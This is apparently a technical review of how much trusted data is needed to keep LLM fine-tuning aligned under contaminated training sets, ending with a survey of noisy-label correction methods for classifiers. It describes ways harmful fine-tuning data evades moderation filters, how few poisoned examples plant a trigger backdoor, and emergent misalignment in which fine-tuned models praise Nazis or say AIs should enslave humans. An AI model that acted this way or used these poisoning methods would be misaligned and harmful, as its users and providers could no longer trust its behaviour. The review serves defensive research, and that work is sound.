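# How much trusted data is needed to keep fine-tuning aligned when the training set is contaminated

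## Trusted data, contaminated data and how little contamination it takes

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers first pretrain it on a vast body of text, then train it further to be an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Researchers call a model aligned when it behaves as its developers intend, which normally includes being truthful and refusing to help with harm. Developers align models mainly through instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of its answers steer the training.

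Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, to handle insurance claims or write in a company's style, for instance. Each example pairs a prompt with a response, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. Formally, it minimises the sum over all examples of −log p(response | prompt), where p is the probability that the model gives to the response. No term in that sum depends on whether the response is true or safe, so a wrong answer about chest pain changes the parameters by the same rule as a right one. The sum also has no term that holds the model to its earlier alignment.

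### Training on other people's data

Many users who fine-tune a model do not own it. A provider such as OpenAI keeps the parameters on its own servers, trains the model on examples the customer uploads, and gives the customer access to the resulting private version. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) warned in a policy brief that this service brings the risks of a closed model closer to those of a model whose parameters anyone can download.

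A provider can screen the training file before fine-tuning, but screening can miss harmful data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran 100 openly harmful examples through several filters. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17 of the instructions and 21 of the answers, and the fine-tuning service's own check flagged nothing. GPT-4, prompted with the usage policy and asked to judge the examples, caught all 100. But it caught none of a second batch of ten examples, which contained no toxic content and trained the model to adopt an obedient new identity. After ten passes over those ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 87.3% of test requests, up from none. These filters are now old, but their age is less likely to explain the second result, because an example can do damage even when its text contains nothing for a filter to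 detect.

A **trusted set** contains examples that people have checked well enough to use as a standard for correct or safe behaviour. The **contaminated set** is the fine-tuning data, an unknown share of which teaches harmful or wrong behaviour, though most of it may be good. The **contamination count** is the number of bad examples in this set, and the **contamination rate** is their share of it. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026), which tests a defence for fine-tuning services, uses a typical setup of 1,000 customer examples. Most are school mathematics problems and 100 are harmful, so the contamination rate is 10%. If the provider adds 50 checked examples, the **trusted fraction** (trusted examples divided by all training examples) is 50 in 1,050, a little under 5%.

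A trusted set's coverage matters as much as its size. Coverage is the extent to which the set includes the kinds of harm that the model would learn from the contaminated set or encounter in deployment. For example, fifty refusals to explain bomb-making provide no standard for judging tax advice.

### Four kinds of contamination

The most obvious kind of contaminated data is the openly harmful answer, such as one that helps with a crime when asked. A competent reader recognises it at once.

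Subtly wrong advice is harder to spot. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) includes an example in which a user reports a drooping eyelid during stressful weeks at work. The answer attributes it to muscle fatigue and advises against seeing a doctor unless it becomes painful, but a drooping eyelid can be a sign of a neurological disorder. The answer is calm and specific, so a reviewer without medical training might well approve it.

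Such data can affect much more than a model's medical advice. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazi ideology and the claim that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other fields. Correct answers to the same questions did not cause it, and subtly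 wrong answers caused slightly more of it than cartoonishly wrong ones.

Then there is data with nothing wrong in it that still weakens a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues noticed this in 2023, when one pass over Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. A year later He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked which of the harmless examples were responsible. For each one they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that example would move the parameters. They averaged the gradients of ten harmful answers, did the same for ten refusals of the same requests, and scored each harmless example z as

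g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe

so that a high score marks an example whose training effect resembles that of harmful data and differs from that of refusals. A second method compared the model's internal representations of the examples instead. With the second method, the 100 top-ranked Alpaca examples brought Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, to harmful answers on 71% of test requests. A random 100 brought it to 13%. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions, which no reviewer would think to remove. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, have since described the loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning as a critical failure mode, since well-meaning developers are mostly unaware of it. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) has a separate category, "seemingly benign", for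 data that someone has chosen to misalign a model without being explicitly harmful.

The last kind is poisoned data with a trigger. An attacker adds examples that pair a particular word or phrase in the prompt with bad behaviour. The trained model then has a backdoor, meaning it behaves badly when the phrase appears and normally otherwise. Qi and colleagues built one in GPT-3.5 Turbo from 100 triggered harmful examples and 100 refusals without the trigger. On ordinary test requests, the model looked nearly as safe as the original, giving harmful answers 4.2% of the time. With the trigger added, it gave harmful answers 63.3% of the time.

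These findings have held up well enough that *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (November 2026), a paper on defending code-writing models, starts from the premise that limited harmful fine-tuning weakens alignment and that covertly harmful or seemingly benign data also carry risks.

### How researchers measure the damage

The most common measure is the harmful response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Papers also call it attack success rate or harmful score. Qi and colleagues used 330 requests, thirty in each of eleven categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. An older and cheaper method searches the answers for refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as harmful.

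The measured rate of harmful responses can depend heavily on the scoring method. He et al. trained a model on 100 openly harmful examples and scored its responses in two ways. The rate was 95.3% with a keyword search and 65.8% with a judge model that marked down vague and repetitive answers. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly, even when the papers use the same name for the measure.

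Emergent misalignment appears when nobody has asked for anything harmful, so it needs another kind of test. Betley and colleagues ask the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sample many answers. A GPT-4o judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge removes incoherent answers. Wang and colleagues use 44 prompts and a stricter grader, which counts an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent or promotes illegal or unethical acts, but not if it only expresses a wish for more power.

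A model can pass a refusal test, which uses harmful requests, and fail a misalignment test, which uses innocent questions, or the reverse. Betley and colleagues compared the two directly and found that models trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests but gave misaligned answers to innocent questions. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but showed no comparable misalignment elsewhere. A trusted set made entirely of refusals covers only harmful requests, and a developer who then runs only a refusal test will miss any misalignment in the model's answers to innocent questions.

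### Does contamination act by rate or by count?

Whether the damage depends on the rate of bad examples or their count matters a good deal when planning a trusted set. If it depends on the rate, a developer can dilute bad data with good, and a large file with a few bad examples is fairly safe. If it depends on the count, dilution doesn't help, and larger files are more dangerous because they contain more bad examples at the same rate.

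In 2023, Qi and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Its harmful response rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Fifty examples gave 87.0% and a hundred gave 91.8%, so nearly all of the increase came from the first ten. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, after five parameter updates, and to about 80% with fifty. But every training example was harmful, so these results don't show whether the effect depends on the number of harmful examples or on their share of the training set.

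Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mix of ordinary harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with a trigger and a compliant answer. They used equal numbers of the two kinds of harmful request and varied the amount of harmless material, so that the clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed with the amount of clean data.

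A second experiment gives the clearest figures. Here the backdoor was innocuous, a switch from English to German, and the model was GPT-3.5 Turbo. With files of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the backdoor passed 80% success at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples each time. In the smallest file that is a contamination rate of 5 to 9%. In the largest it is under 0.1%, so low that a random check of 500 examples would more likely than not contain no poison at all. The researchers fitted a formula to these runs, with n for the size of the file and b for the number of poisoned examples:

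success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Solving for b at a target success rate s gives

b ≈ ln[ ln(n/2) / ln(1/s) ] / ln(1/0.9)

in which the size of the file enters only through the logarithm of a logarithm. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds about five to the number of poisoned examples needed, whatever the target. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same runs, so the exact form deserves little weight. The near-flatness does not depend on it.

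However, this near-constant number of poisoned examples depends on the training settings and the order of the data. In files of 1,000 examples, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers cut the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) to a sixteenth of its starting value. The number stays nearly constant when the poison is scattered at random through the file, but when all the poison came at the beginning, long training on clean data afterwards almost eliminated the backdoor.

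Work on emergent misalignment reports much higher thresholds, expressed as rates. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, always 6,000 in total. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong for subtly incorrect health advice, and once 75% were insecure for code. With 5% bad data, a feature inside the model that the researchers had linked to toxic characters was already more active, though the misalignment score was still zero.

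The study by Ouyang and colleagues has the most quotable answer, and it needs careful reading. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, with 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of them incorrect, in coding, finance, health and law. The conclusion says that performance and safety deteriorate dramatically from as little as 10% incorrect data. The abstract makes that claim for performance and exempts moral alignment. The results section calls the effects of 10 to 25% incorrect data "insignificant" on both. The misalignment results that the paper prints, as the share of answers that the judge scored as evil, agree with the results section:

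| Incorrect examples (of 6,000) | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (600) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% (1,500) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% (3,000) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% (4,500) | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 90% (5,400) | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% |

For code the rate is zero throughout, and the table for health repeats the finance figures, so it adds no evidence. Quality within each field also held up at low levels of contamination. With 10% insecure code, 3% of coding answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 4% for the original GPT-4o, and the figure reached 29% only when three quarters of the data were bad. The share of answers that the judge called excellent did fall early, in finance from 89% to 16% with 10% obvious errors. The errors may not have caused this drop, because the paper's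 "100% correct" point is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning. There is no model trained on wholly correct data to compare with, and fine-tuning of any sort might have made the answers plainer. In the safety data, the steep decline comes above 50% incorrect data, not at 10 to 25% as the paper's conclusion states.

Fewer than a hundred bad examples in 100,000 are enough for one kind of contamination, while another takes 1,500 in 6,000 or more. Part of the gap may come from the design of the experiments. Neither GPT-4o study changed the size of the file, so rate and count rose together, and a threshold of 25% could equally be a threshold of 1,500 examples. But the two kinds also likely differ because the clean examples contradict the bad ones in only one of them. In the mixtures of right and wrong health advice, both sorts of answer responded to the same sort of question with no signal to separate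 them, so adding more of one reduced the influence of the other, and the rate of bad examples would matter. In the German experiment, no clean example contained the trigger, so none taught the model a different response to it, and the count of bad examples would matter rather than the rate.

Openly harmful examples fit this account reasonably well. School mathematics problems contain no harmful requests, so they can't show the model a different way to answer them, whereas refusals can. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful response rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%, though still far above the original 1.8%.

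Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide stronger support in *Conditional misalignment*, where they diluted insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained with only 5%. Because code and conversation look different, the model could learn bad behaviour for one context and good behaviour for the other, and the coding context became something like a trigger that nobody planted. High thresholds for emergent misalignment therefore depend partly on the test, because they mark the point at which bad behaviour spreads to prompts unlike the training data. A developer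 who relies on them will underestimate the effect of smaller amounts of contamination. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that in some settings clean data even make a backdoor stronger.

For harmless-looking data, neither the rate nor the count of bad examples is much use, because no line separates them from the rest. He and colleagues selected 100 examples in every experiment, yet the harmful response rate ranged from 3.8%, for the Alpaca examples that their gradient score ranked lowest, to 71%, for those that the representation method ranked highest. The choice of examples matters more here than their number. The same may be true of bad advice. Earlier work sorted such data only into benign and malign, while *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines which individual examples cause emergent misalignment.

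### Three jobs for a trusted set

A developer with a trusted set can put it to work before, during or after fine-tuning, and the amount needed depends on which.

Before training, it can help to compare each unchecked example with the trusted ones and remove, or give less weight to, those that would make the model less aligned. He et al. ranked whole datasets using ten harmful answers and ten refusals, so the trusted set can be tiny compared with the data it sorts, provided its coverage is good.

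Mixing means adding trusted examples to the fine-tuning file and training on both. The effect of the trusted examples depends on their number relative to the contamination. When Qi and colleagues mixed refusals with 100 harmful examples, the model's harmful response rate was 72.1% with ten refusals and 26.4% with fifty. Adding another fifty lowered it by only about three more percentage points. Fine-tuners rarely have the data that first aligned the model, so they use other safety examples in its place, known as proxy safety data.

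Repair is a short further round of training on trusted examples alone, after the model has been damaged. The reported amounts of trusted data are smaller for repair than for any other method. Wang and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment in a GPT-4o model to almost 0% on their test with 35 training steps of four secure-code examples each. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single safe example restored refusals after fine-tuning on harmful data, regardless of how many harmful examples were used.

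## How a small clean set corrects or reweights noisy labels

Researchers developed the idea of a small trusted set for classifiers, before language models became assistants. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes, such as the ten kinds of animal and vehicle in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs. Every example has one correct label, and label noise means that some of the recorded labels are wrong. These errors can come from hurried annotators or from programs that label product photographs using the surrounding text. A large neural network can memorise the wrong labels as well as the correct ones.

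With a trusted set, a developer can estimate how the untrusted labels go wrong and correct for the errors during training. Alternatively, the developer can give less weight to untrusted examples that would change the network's parameters in a different direction from the trusted ones. Papers in this field call the trusted set "gold", "clean", "validation" or "meta-data".

### Gold Loss Correction

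Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, proposed a method of correction. Write y for an example's true label and ỹ for the label it carries in the untrusted data. The corruption matrix C has one row and one column for each class, and its entry

C_ij = p(ỹ = j | y = i)

is the probability that an example of class i carries the label j. If 40% of cats carry the label "dog" and the rest carry their own, the cat row has 0.6 in the cat column, 0.4 in the dog column and zeros elsewhere.

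The untrusted data do not reveal C directly, because their true labels are missing. Gold Loss Correction estimates it in two steps and then uses it in a third:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the untrusted data, wrong labels included. For an input x it outputs p̂(ỹ = j | x), the probability that x would carry the label j in those data.
2. Run this classifier on the trusted examples whose true class is i, and average its outputs. If A_i is the set of those examples, the estimate is Ĉ_ij = (1/|A_i|) Σ p̂(ỹ = j | x), summed over the x in A_i.
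3. Train a new classifier on all the data, with the ordinary loss on trusted examples and a corrected loss on untrusted ones.

The corrected loss compares the recorded label with the label that the new classifier would expect after corruption. If s_i is the probability that it gives to class i, an untrusted example with label j has the loss

−log Σ_i s_i Ĉ_ij

Suppose again that 40% of cats are labelled "dog", and that dogs are always labelled correctly. If the new classifier gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, the predicted probability of the label "dog" is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46. If the recorded label is "dog", the corrected loss is −log 0.46, or about 0.78. The ordinary loss would be −log 0.1, or about 2.30, and would push the classifier much harder towards the wrong answer.

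The averaging in step 2 assumes that ỹ and y are conditionally independent given x, which means that once the input is known, the true label gives no further information about the noisy one. The assumption is needed because the matrix requires p(ỹ | y, x), but the classifier from step 1 is trained without y and can only estimate p(ỹ | x). The two are equal if the assumption holds. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it reasonable, since whoever produces noisy labels usually has no access to the true ones. They also prove that it holds whenever the input determines the true label, as when a photograph can only be of a cat.

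The corrected loss also assumes that label noise depends only on the true class. It applies the same row of the noise matrix to every cat, so it treats a blurred cat and a sharp one as equally likely to be mislabeled. Training on the trusted examples without correction relaxes this assumption a little, but the matrix still cannot represent noise that varies within a class.

To test the method, Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted labels at eleven strengths, from 0 to 100%, and measured the test error at each. Uniform noise replaces labels with random ones, while "flipped" noise changes labels in each class to one particular wrong class. The table gives the area under the error curve in per cent, which is roughly the average error over all strengths, so lower is better.

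| Task and noise | Training | 5% trusted | 10% trusted | 25% trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, flipped | Gold Loss Correction | 6.6 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| | Trusted data only | 39.6 | 31.3 | 17.4 |
| | All data, no correction | 53.3 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | Gold Loss Correction | 42.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| | Trusted data only | 82.4 | 67.3 | 52.2 |
| | All data, no correction | 48.8 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
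| Twitter tagging, uniform | Gold Loss Correction | 31.0 | 22.3 | 15.5 |
| | Trusted data only | 35.9 | 23.6 | 16.3 |
| | All data, no correction | 37.1 | 33.5 | 25.5 |

On CIFAR-10 with flipped labels, 2,500 trusted photographs among 50,000 were nearly enough for the correction to work well, and using five times as many lowered the error by only half a point. Training on the 2,500 alone gave an error of 39.6%, because that is too few to teach an image classifier from scratch. Training on everything without correction gave 53.3%, because at high noise levels the network learns the wrong labels. The correction does much better because flips destroy little information. If the developer knows that nearly every cat is labeled "dog", then the label "dog" is good evidence of a cat.

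The trusted photographs were needed mainly to establish which classes had been mislabeled as which. An earlier correction, which estimates the label-corruption matrix without any trusted data, did about as well on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise (9.1% error, against 9.0% for Gold Loss Correction with 5% trusted data). With label flips its error was 38.6%, because there is no way to tell from the untrusted data alone that a confidently predicted majority label is wrong.

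Uniform noise does destroy information. At full strength, it makes the untrusted labels worthless, so the classifier can learn only from the trusted ones. On CIFAR-100, which has as many photographs as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, the figure was still falling steeply between 10% and 25% trusted data. The Twitter task is to tag each word of a tweet with one of 25 parts of speech. With uniform noise, the correction beat training on the trusted words alone by 4.9 points at 5% trusted data and by only 0.8 points at 25%. The whole training set holds about 1,300 tweets, and the tagger starts from word representations pretrained on other text, so it can learn a lot from a few trusted tweets. With flipped labels and 5% trusted data, the corrected tagger's figure was 15.8, less than half the figure from training on the trusted words alone.

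Tests with deliberately corrupted labels favor the method, because the corruption is generated from a matrix, as the method assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested it on CIFAR-10 with labels from a poorly trained classifier that was right 40% of the time. With 1% trusted data, the correction reduced the test error only from 28.3% to 26.9%, and with 10% from 25.9% to 19.2%. They attribute the small gain at 1% to low bias in these labels, which left less to correct. Another likely reason is that a weak classifier's mistakes depend on the photograph, so one matrix row doesn't fit a whole class. The conditional-independence assumption, however, holds exactly in this test.

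### How many trusted examples the matrix needs

Each entry of the estimated matrix is an average over n trusted examples of one class. Every term in the average lies between 0 and 1, so if the true average is c, the variance of a term is at most c(1−c). The standard error of the entry is therefore at most

√(c(1−c)/n)

For the cats, c is 0.4. With 25 trusted cats, the error is at most √(0.24/25), or about 0.10, so an estimate of 0.3 or 0.5 would not be unusual. With 250, the error is at most about 0.03. Trusting 5% of CIFAR-100 gives roughly 25 trusted photographs per class, and trusting 5% of CIFAR-10 gives roughly 250.

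The formula does not include the size of the untrusted set. If the classifier in step 1 is just as good, 250 trusted examples per class estimate the matrix as accurately with a million untrusted examples as with 50,000. The trusted fraction is therefore a poor unit for planning, although Hendrycks and colleagues report most of their results in it. The number of classes matters far more, because reducing the error to 0.03 for every such entry takes about 270 trusted examples per class, or 2,700 in total for ten classes and 27,000 for a hundred.

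These totals also assume that each class has the same number of trusted examples. If a developer draws the trusted set at random and one class makes up 1% of the data, 2,500 draws yield about 25 examples of that class. If a class has no trusted examples, the average in step 2 can't be computed for it.

The bound is pessimistic for Gold Loss Correction, though, because it describes the worst case, in which every output is exactly 0 or 1, whereas this method averages probabilities. When corruption follows one row per class, a perfect noisy classifier would output that row for every trusted photograph of the class, so one photograph would be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues compared their estimate with a simpler one that counts only the classifier's top choice for each trusted example. On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise and 5% trusted data, the simpler version gave 22.4 instead of 9.0. Counting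 top choices is biased. If 70% of cats are labeled "dog", for example, the top choice is "dog" for nearly all of them, and the estimate comes out close to 1 instead of 0.7.

When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the estimated matrix with the true one on CIFAR-100, with flipped labels and 5% trusted data, the result improved by 0.96 percentage points. About 25 trusted examples per class were therefore enough to estimate a matrix that worked almost as well as the true one. The researchers did not repeat this with uniform noise, but the improvement there, from 42.4 to 27.3, probably came more from training on the extra trusted photographs than from a better matrix.

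Clothing1M has natural label noise. It is a collection of a million shop photographs with labels scraped from sellers' text, and it includes 50,000 photographs labelled by people. Hendrycks and colleagues reached 80.67% accuracy using all 50,000. The same training procedure reached 79.03% with a matrix estimated the earlier way, without trusted data. The better matrix therefore added 1.64 percentage points when there were that many trusted examples to train on.

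*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) analyses a newer estimator, which selects the examples most likely to belong to each class and estimates the matrix from their labels. Its error includes both variance and a bias that more examples do not remove. The bias is inversely proportional to the margin between the matrix's diagonal entry and the largest competing entry, so the estimate gets worse when the correct label is only slightly more common than the most common wrong one. A trusted set avoids this problem because it supplies the true classes.

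### Weights from gradients

In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) weight each untrusted example by its effect on the trusted set. They use no matrix and make no assumption about how the labels went wrong.

Let f_i(θ) be the loss on untrusted example i when the network's parameters are θ, and let G(θ) be the average loss on the trusted set. The best weights are those for which a network, fully trained with them, has the lowest trusted loss. That is bilevel selection, and solving it exactly would take a complete training run for every set of weights one wanted to try. Ren and colleagues look only one step ahead. If example i has weight ε_i in a training step of size α, the new parameters are

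θ′ = θ − α Σ_i ε_i ∇f_i(θ)

where ∇ denotes the gradient. By the chain rule, the trusted loss after that step changes with ε_i, starting from zero, at the rate

∂G(θ′)/∂ε_i = −α ∇G(θ)·∇f_i(θ)

A little more weight on example i thus lowers the trusted loss when the two gradients have a positive dot product, and raises it when they have a negative one. One step of gradient descent on the weights makes each of them proportional to its dot product. Negative weights make training unstable, so Ren and colleagues set those to zero:

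w_i ∝ max(0, ∇G(θ)·∇f_i(θ))

They then scale the weights in each batch to add up to one, take the actual training step, and start again with the next batch. This takes about three times as long as ordinary training. He et al. ranked harmless-looking fine-tuning data with the same kind of dot product.

For a simple layered network, Ren and colleagues show that the dot product is a sum over layers, and that each term is the product of two similarities, one between the trusted and untrusted examples' inputs to the layer and one between the gradients at its output. If the inputs have nothing in common, the term is close to zero however wrong the label is. Trusted examples are therefore informative only about data that resemble them, and an untrusted example unlike all of them receives a weight near zero even when its label is correct.

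Ren and colleagues used small trusted sets in these experiments, with 1,000 photographs for uniform noise and ten per class for background noise, in which labels from every class turn into one "background" class. With 40% background noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 86.7%. Training on the noisy data and then briefly on the same 100 trusted photographs achieved much of that gain with less computation, reaching 82.8%, or 85.2% if the noisy training stopped early.

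With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, random weights, which use no trusted data, reached 86.1% accuracy, nearly matching the 86.9% that the gradient rule reached with 1,000 trusted photographs. Ren and colleagues suspect that random weights make it harder for the network to memorise individual labels, which is enough when the errors have no pattern. With background noise, random weights reached only 69.5%. Experiments with random errors are therefore weak evidence about the value of a trusted set against harmful fine-tuning data, which are not random errors.

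Ren and colleagues also varied the size of the trusted set on CIFAR-10, with 40% of the labels flipped to a single class. With 15 trusted photographs in total, their method's accuracy was about two points lower than with larger sets, and it stopped improving beyond 100. Fine-tuning on the trusted photographs did much worse than their method with 15 and caught up at around 1,000. It is less surprising that so few photographs were enough for their method given that every wrong label pointed to the same class, which left only one kind of mistake to detect.

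*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses the trusted set to train a small second network that maps an example's loss to a weight between 0 and 1, rather than finding a separate weight for each example at each step. This network has a single hidden layer of 100 units, or about 300 parameters. The update to those parameters contains the same dot product, so examples whose gradients agree with the trusted gradient raise the weight assigned at their level of loss, and the others lower it. The learned weight falls as loss rises when labels are noisy, but rises with loss when labels are correct and the classes are very unequal in size. The weights fluctuate less during training than those of Ren and colleagues, but the method cannot distinguish a wrong label from a difficult correct one when both examples have the same loss, because it gives them the same weight.

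Shu and colleagues used 1,000 trusted photographs on CIFAR and 7,000 on Clothing1M, and did not test other sizes. They ran all three methods on the same data:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | No correction | Ren and colleagues | Gold Loss Correction | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 79.95 | 72.99 | 73.75 | 78.76 |
| 40% uniform | 51.11 | 60.79 | 61.31 | 67.73 |
| 60% uniform | 30.92 | 48.15 | 50.81 | 58.75 |
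| 40% flipped | 43.01 | 50.98 | 62.22 | 58.64 |

The flipped row comes from a different network, whose accuracy without noise was 70.50%. Gold Loss Correction does best on flips, where its matrix lets it learn from wrong labels that reweighting can only discard. In the top row, where the labels were already correct, every method lost accuracy, and Ren and colleagues' method lost seven points. A developer who does not know whether a dataset is contaminated may therefore reduce accuracy by applying these methods to clean data.

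In their own comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues got much worse results for gradient reweighting. On CIFAR-100 with uniform noise and 5% trusted data, the method had an average error of 68.5, compared with 48.8 without correction. The average includes noise levels at which almost no correct labels remain to select, but that can explain only part of the gap. Ren and colleagues and Shu and colleagues both found a clear benefit at 40% noise, so the method is probably sensitive to its setup.

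*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) finds a weakness in the reweighting rule. It proves that, for two classes and very wide networks, training passes through three phases. The weights of wrongly labelled examples first fall to zero, then stay there while the network fits the trusted set. Once the trusted loss is close to zero, its gradient is too, and nothing then guarantees that these weights stay at zero. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they slowly drifted away from it. The proof assumes that examples of the same class have similar gradients and that examples of different classes do not. The weights are easier to disturb when the trusted set is small, and a network can probably fit a small set sooner. The experiments on photographs used 2,000 trusted examples.

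### Why not just train on the trusted examples?

All these methods use the trusted set to supervise training on other data. Training directly on the trusted examples may be more useful, though it was not in the image experiments. When Ren and colleagues trained a network on only their 1,000 trusted images, it reached 46.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9.9% on CIFAR-100, far below what reweighting achieved.

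The result is different with language models. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested methods for noisy labels on eight English datasets labeled by simple rules such as keyword matches. The tasks included sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of reviews and finding names in sentences. Every method started from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The published methods, including that of Ren and colleagues, all used trusted examples, if only to decide when to stop training. Without any, they performed about as well as the labeling rules themselves or worse.

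Zhu and colleagues then took the trusted examples that one of the best methods was using for such decisions and trained on them directly. With fewer than five examples per class, the more elaborate method did better. With ten per class, direct training did better on most of the classification tasks. Direct training needed more examples for finding names. On one dataset 50 trusted sentences were enough, and on another it took 400, which was still only about 0.3% of the noisy data available.

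They also tried simply training on the noisy data first and then on the trusted examples. Even with five trusted examples per class, the elaborate methods barely beat this approach. With fifty per class, the noisy data added less than one percentage point on six of the eight datasets.

The contrast with the photographs very likely comes from pretraining. The image networks began with random parameters and had to learn what a cat looks like from the examples. RoBERTa already represents most of what a sentiment classifier needs, so a few dozen examples are enough to specify the task. When Zhu and colleagues substituted versions pretrained on only one million or ten million words, those models did little or no better than the noisy labels they were trained on. Modern language models are much more like RoBERTa than like a fresh image network, so the objection is fairly strong in their case.

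In the same study, Zhu and colleagues varied the share of trusted examples whose correct label matched the label that the rules had given. Performance was best when around half matched and fell substantially when more than 70% did. A trusted example that agrees with the noisy label corrects nothing, so a large, accurate trusted set can still be of little use if it happens to leave out the examples that the rules mislabeled.

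Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the datasets were too easy. They measured how many trusted labels it takes for training on those labels alone to match training that also uses the noisy data. On four of six older datasets, it took fewer than 200. It took more than 1,000 on two harder datasets, one of bank customers' questions in 77 categories and one of product reviews in 31. On a dataset of unfair clauses in online terms of service, 200 trusted labels were not enough. Training on them alone scored 0.35, compared with 0.58 when the noisy data was added, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts all nine classes equally. More than 90% of the sentences belong to a single class, so a random trusted set contains very few examples of most kinds of unfair clause.

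The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels spread over 77 kinds of question is about 13 per kind, close to the ten per class at which Zhu and colleagues saw direct training start to do better. The total number of trusted labels needed to reach that point depends heavily on how many kinds of example there are and how rare some of them are. It also rises when the noisy labels are better. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues improved the labelling rules for a dataset on chemicals and proteins, the number rose from about 800 to about 1,600.

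### What does not carry over to open-ended text

Some work on language models still treats the task as classification. *REALM* (2026) fine-tunes them on noisy annotations by estimating how reliable each annotator is, and it assumes a fixed list of possible answers, as in multiple-choice questions or toxicity labels. The examples that turn an assistant harmful are instead free-form responses, which have no such list and usually have many acceptable alternatives.

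*Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) applies a corruption matrix to text by treating each token, the word or fragment of a word a model writes at each step, as a class. Each position in the text has its own matrix, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, each matrix would have about a billion entries, far more than any small trusted set could estimate. The approach also assumes that one token goes wrong while those before it remain correct, but bad medical advice is usually wrong as a whole, with each sentence following naturally from the last.

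In fine-tuning, even a perfect corruption matrix would lack the main advantage it has in classification. A model trained with Gold Loss Correction can learn from a wrong label because the label has a stable relation to the right one. If cats are often mislabeled as dogs, for example, the label "dog" is some evidence that the image shows a cat. Instructions for making a weapon have no such relation to a good refusal, so a developer can't reconstruct the refusal from them. The proof of conditional independence doesn't apply either, because it requires the input to determine the correct answer, and a prompt doesn't determine a single correct response.

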